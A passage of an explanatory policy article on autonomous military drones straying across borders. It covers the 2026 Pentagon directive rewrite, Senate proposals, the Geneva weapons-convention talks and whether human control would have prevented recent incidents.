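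A drone can obey the time-and-area requirement only if it detects that something has gone wrong. A spoofed drone may not detect this, and a drone with no antenna cannot request instructions from an operator.

The Pentagon counts jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure that designers must consider. But it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels". By that measure, a drone that crosses a border and falls into a lake has arguably done no harm, though the government whose airspace it entered would disagree.

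A more useful standard would limit how often drones may cross a border and require them to fly far enough from it to stay within that limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that tests under jamming show drones drifting sideways with a standard deviation of 8 km, following a normal distribution. If 500 drones fly parallel to a border and 10 km from it, about 53 will drift across. At 25 km, the expected number falls below one. Spoofing could push every drone the same way, which would make this calculation far too optimistic. But a tester could check whether drones meet such a standard, whereas "sufficient confidence" leaves the Pentagon to decide how many crossings are too many.

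### The rewrite of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed".

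These aims conflict for a drone that flies without a radio link to avoid jamming. Its owner cannot monitor or correct it after launch, so on a strict reading it is not controllable. Whoever rewrites the directive will have to decide whether choosing the targets and area in advance is enough control.

The deadline passed on 3 September, and in early December there was still no public sign of a new text. The Pentagon could have finished one without publishing it, although by law it must notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days.

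The Pentagon is setting up a headquarters for autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo set 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers.

In comments quoted by NOTUS, Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's previous update of the directive, was fairly relaxed about the rewrite. He expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That is reasonable as far as hitting enemy targets goes, but a drone that does so very reliably could still stray into a neighbouring country more often than that country's government would tolerate.

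In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident with an autonomous weapon (Gallego, 2026). An enemy might therefore cause such an accident deliberately by interfering with a weapon that the Pentagon had rushed into service. The collapse of Latvia's government after the Rēzekne explosion shows that the political damage could be real, although nobody has proved that Russia steered those drones. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons "in or transiting their territory".

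### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee included detailed rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe for manual control and would have to record how it selected its targets. The bill would also write the Pentagon's review process into law and ban the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon.

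The same committee broadly supports autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to make the most of them. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, directing it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. The Senate bill had not reached the floor by mid-June, and Liang described its path through Congress that summer as uncertain.

Two of the Senate proposals would help after a drone strays. Records of target selection could give investigators evidence that the wreckage alone might not. A database of failures and near misses could reveal that one type of drone kept leaving its planned area. Both would be more useful if the United States shared the results with the country where the drone came down, but Liang does not list such sharing among the proposals. Testing also needs money, and the Pentagon's budget request would have cut funding for its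 operational testing office by two-thirds.

### How one state can block a treaty

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. This rule gives the countries with the most advanced weapons a reason to take part, and also lets them block any proposal they oppose.

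The parties began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has worked on the subject since 2017. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The group has since been working on a longer draft, called the rolling text, which diplomats revise as they negotiate.

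Each limit could help near a border. A weapon that may attack only missiles in flight is unlikely to hit a bus. A limit on area could keep a drone out of a neighbouring country, although it may fail if the drone miscalculates its position. A time limit avoids that weakness if the drone starts its search where its planners expected. At 100 knots, a drone that may search for only 15 minutes can fly about 46 km, so one that starts its search 60 km from a border should run out of time before reaching it.

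The 2023 conclusions contain no rule on overflight, neutral territory or notice to other states. Their limit on the area of operation is meant to help states obey the law of war, mainly by protecting civilians and others whom a force may not attack. A commander could comply with that limit by defining an area that ends at a border, yet leave no margin for navigation errors and give no warning to the country on the other side.

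The convention applies mainly in armed conflict and occupation, so its existing protocols generally do not cover an armed drone that flies among airliners in peacetime, as one did over the Gulf in 2021. But a 2001 amendment allows states to give a new protocol a different scope.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. The parties agreed that the experts should draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, a legal news service, they put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

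Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots puts the number of supporters at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

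The United States and Russia were among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, modelled on a 2023 political declaration on military AI that 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. It has long argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians, and US officials have said that the country might have to build autonomous weapons if its rivals do. Russia raised procedural objections and said that humanitarian law already covered autonomous weapons. It had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

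Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Campaigners saw it as the lowest common denominator, according to a Swiss news report reproduced by Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The experts now have a deadline and a definite task, but any party can still insist that the result be voluntary.

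Russia's argument is strongest on borders. A state that sends an armed drone into another country without permission is already breaking the law, whether a person or a machine selects the target. A new treaty could still require precautions that existing law only implies, such as a safety margin or a working way to disarm the drone.

The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might influence manufacturers and public opinion, but it would not bind Russia, the government most likely to send a drone into those five countries.

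### Would human control have prevented the incidents?

A rule that a person must choose every target would have made little difference to most of the drones that crossed borders. On the available evidence, people had already set the destinations of the drones that hit Galați and Rēzekne. Remote pilots were probably flying the drones that worried the UAE. In most of the air defence mistakes, too, the decision to fire was made by a person, such as the captain of the USS Gettysburg or the operator who shot down flight 752.

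In 2003, a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after an officer had ordered only that the launchers be made ready. A rule requiring a separate decision to fire might have saved the pilot. The Pentagon directive has no such rule for defensive systems, but it requires controls that clearly show what the operator must do and what the machine will do by itself. A warning that the battery would fire once its launchers were ready could have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

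The directive also requires weapons to give operators clear feedback on their status. That rule should already have applied to the Gettysburg, whose crew could not tell which parts of its identification system were working. Even a well-written requirement is of limited use if a navy sends a ship to sea with faults it has known about for weeks.

If investigators described the drones at Zaporizhzhia accurately, a requirement for human approval would have prohibited them. It might not have saved the three civilians, because a remotely piloted drone could also have hit a wall on the way to the petrol station.

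Requiring human approval would matter much more if drones that search for their own targets strayed into a neutral country. Without a link to an operator, such a drone could not get approval, so it would have to hold fire. It could still crash or explode, but it would not attack a farmer's lorry that resembled a military one. The Geneva talks are therefore more relevant to a future danger than to the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

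Those incidents call mainly for aviation and notification rules. Controllers over the Gulf needed transponder signals or advance notice. Latvia needed earlier warning and Ukrainian routes further from its border. Such rules also have limits, because a standard Shahed cannot answer a radio call and no notification rule would stop a government that wanted to test its neighbour's defences.

The experts in Geneva could add a notification clause by 2028, but the United States would have to agree, and it resists any duty to announce military flights in international airspace. It might more readily accept a clause about flights over other countries' territory. Applications to fly a military drone over another country may already have to mention any weapons on board. They could also state whether the drone can select its own targets, where it may attack and what it will do if it loses track of its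 position.
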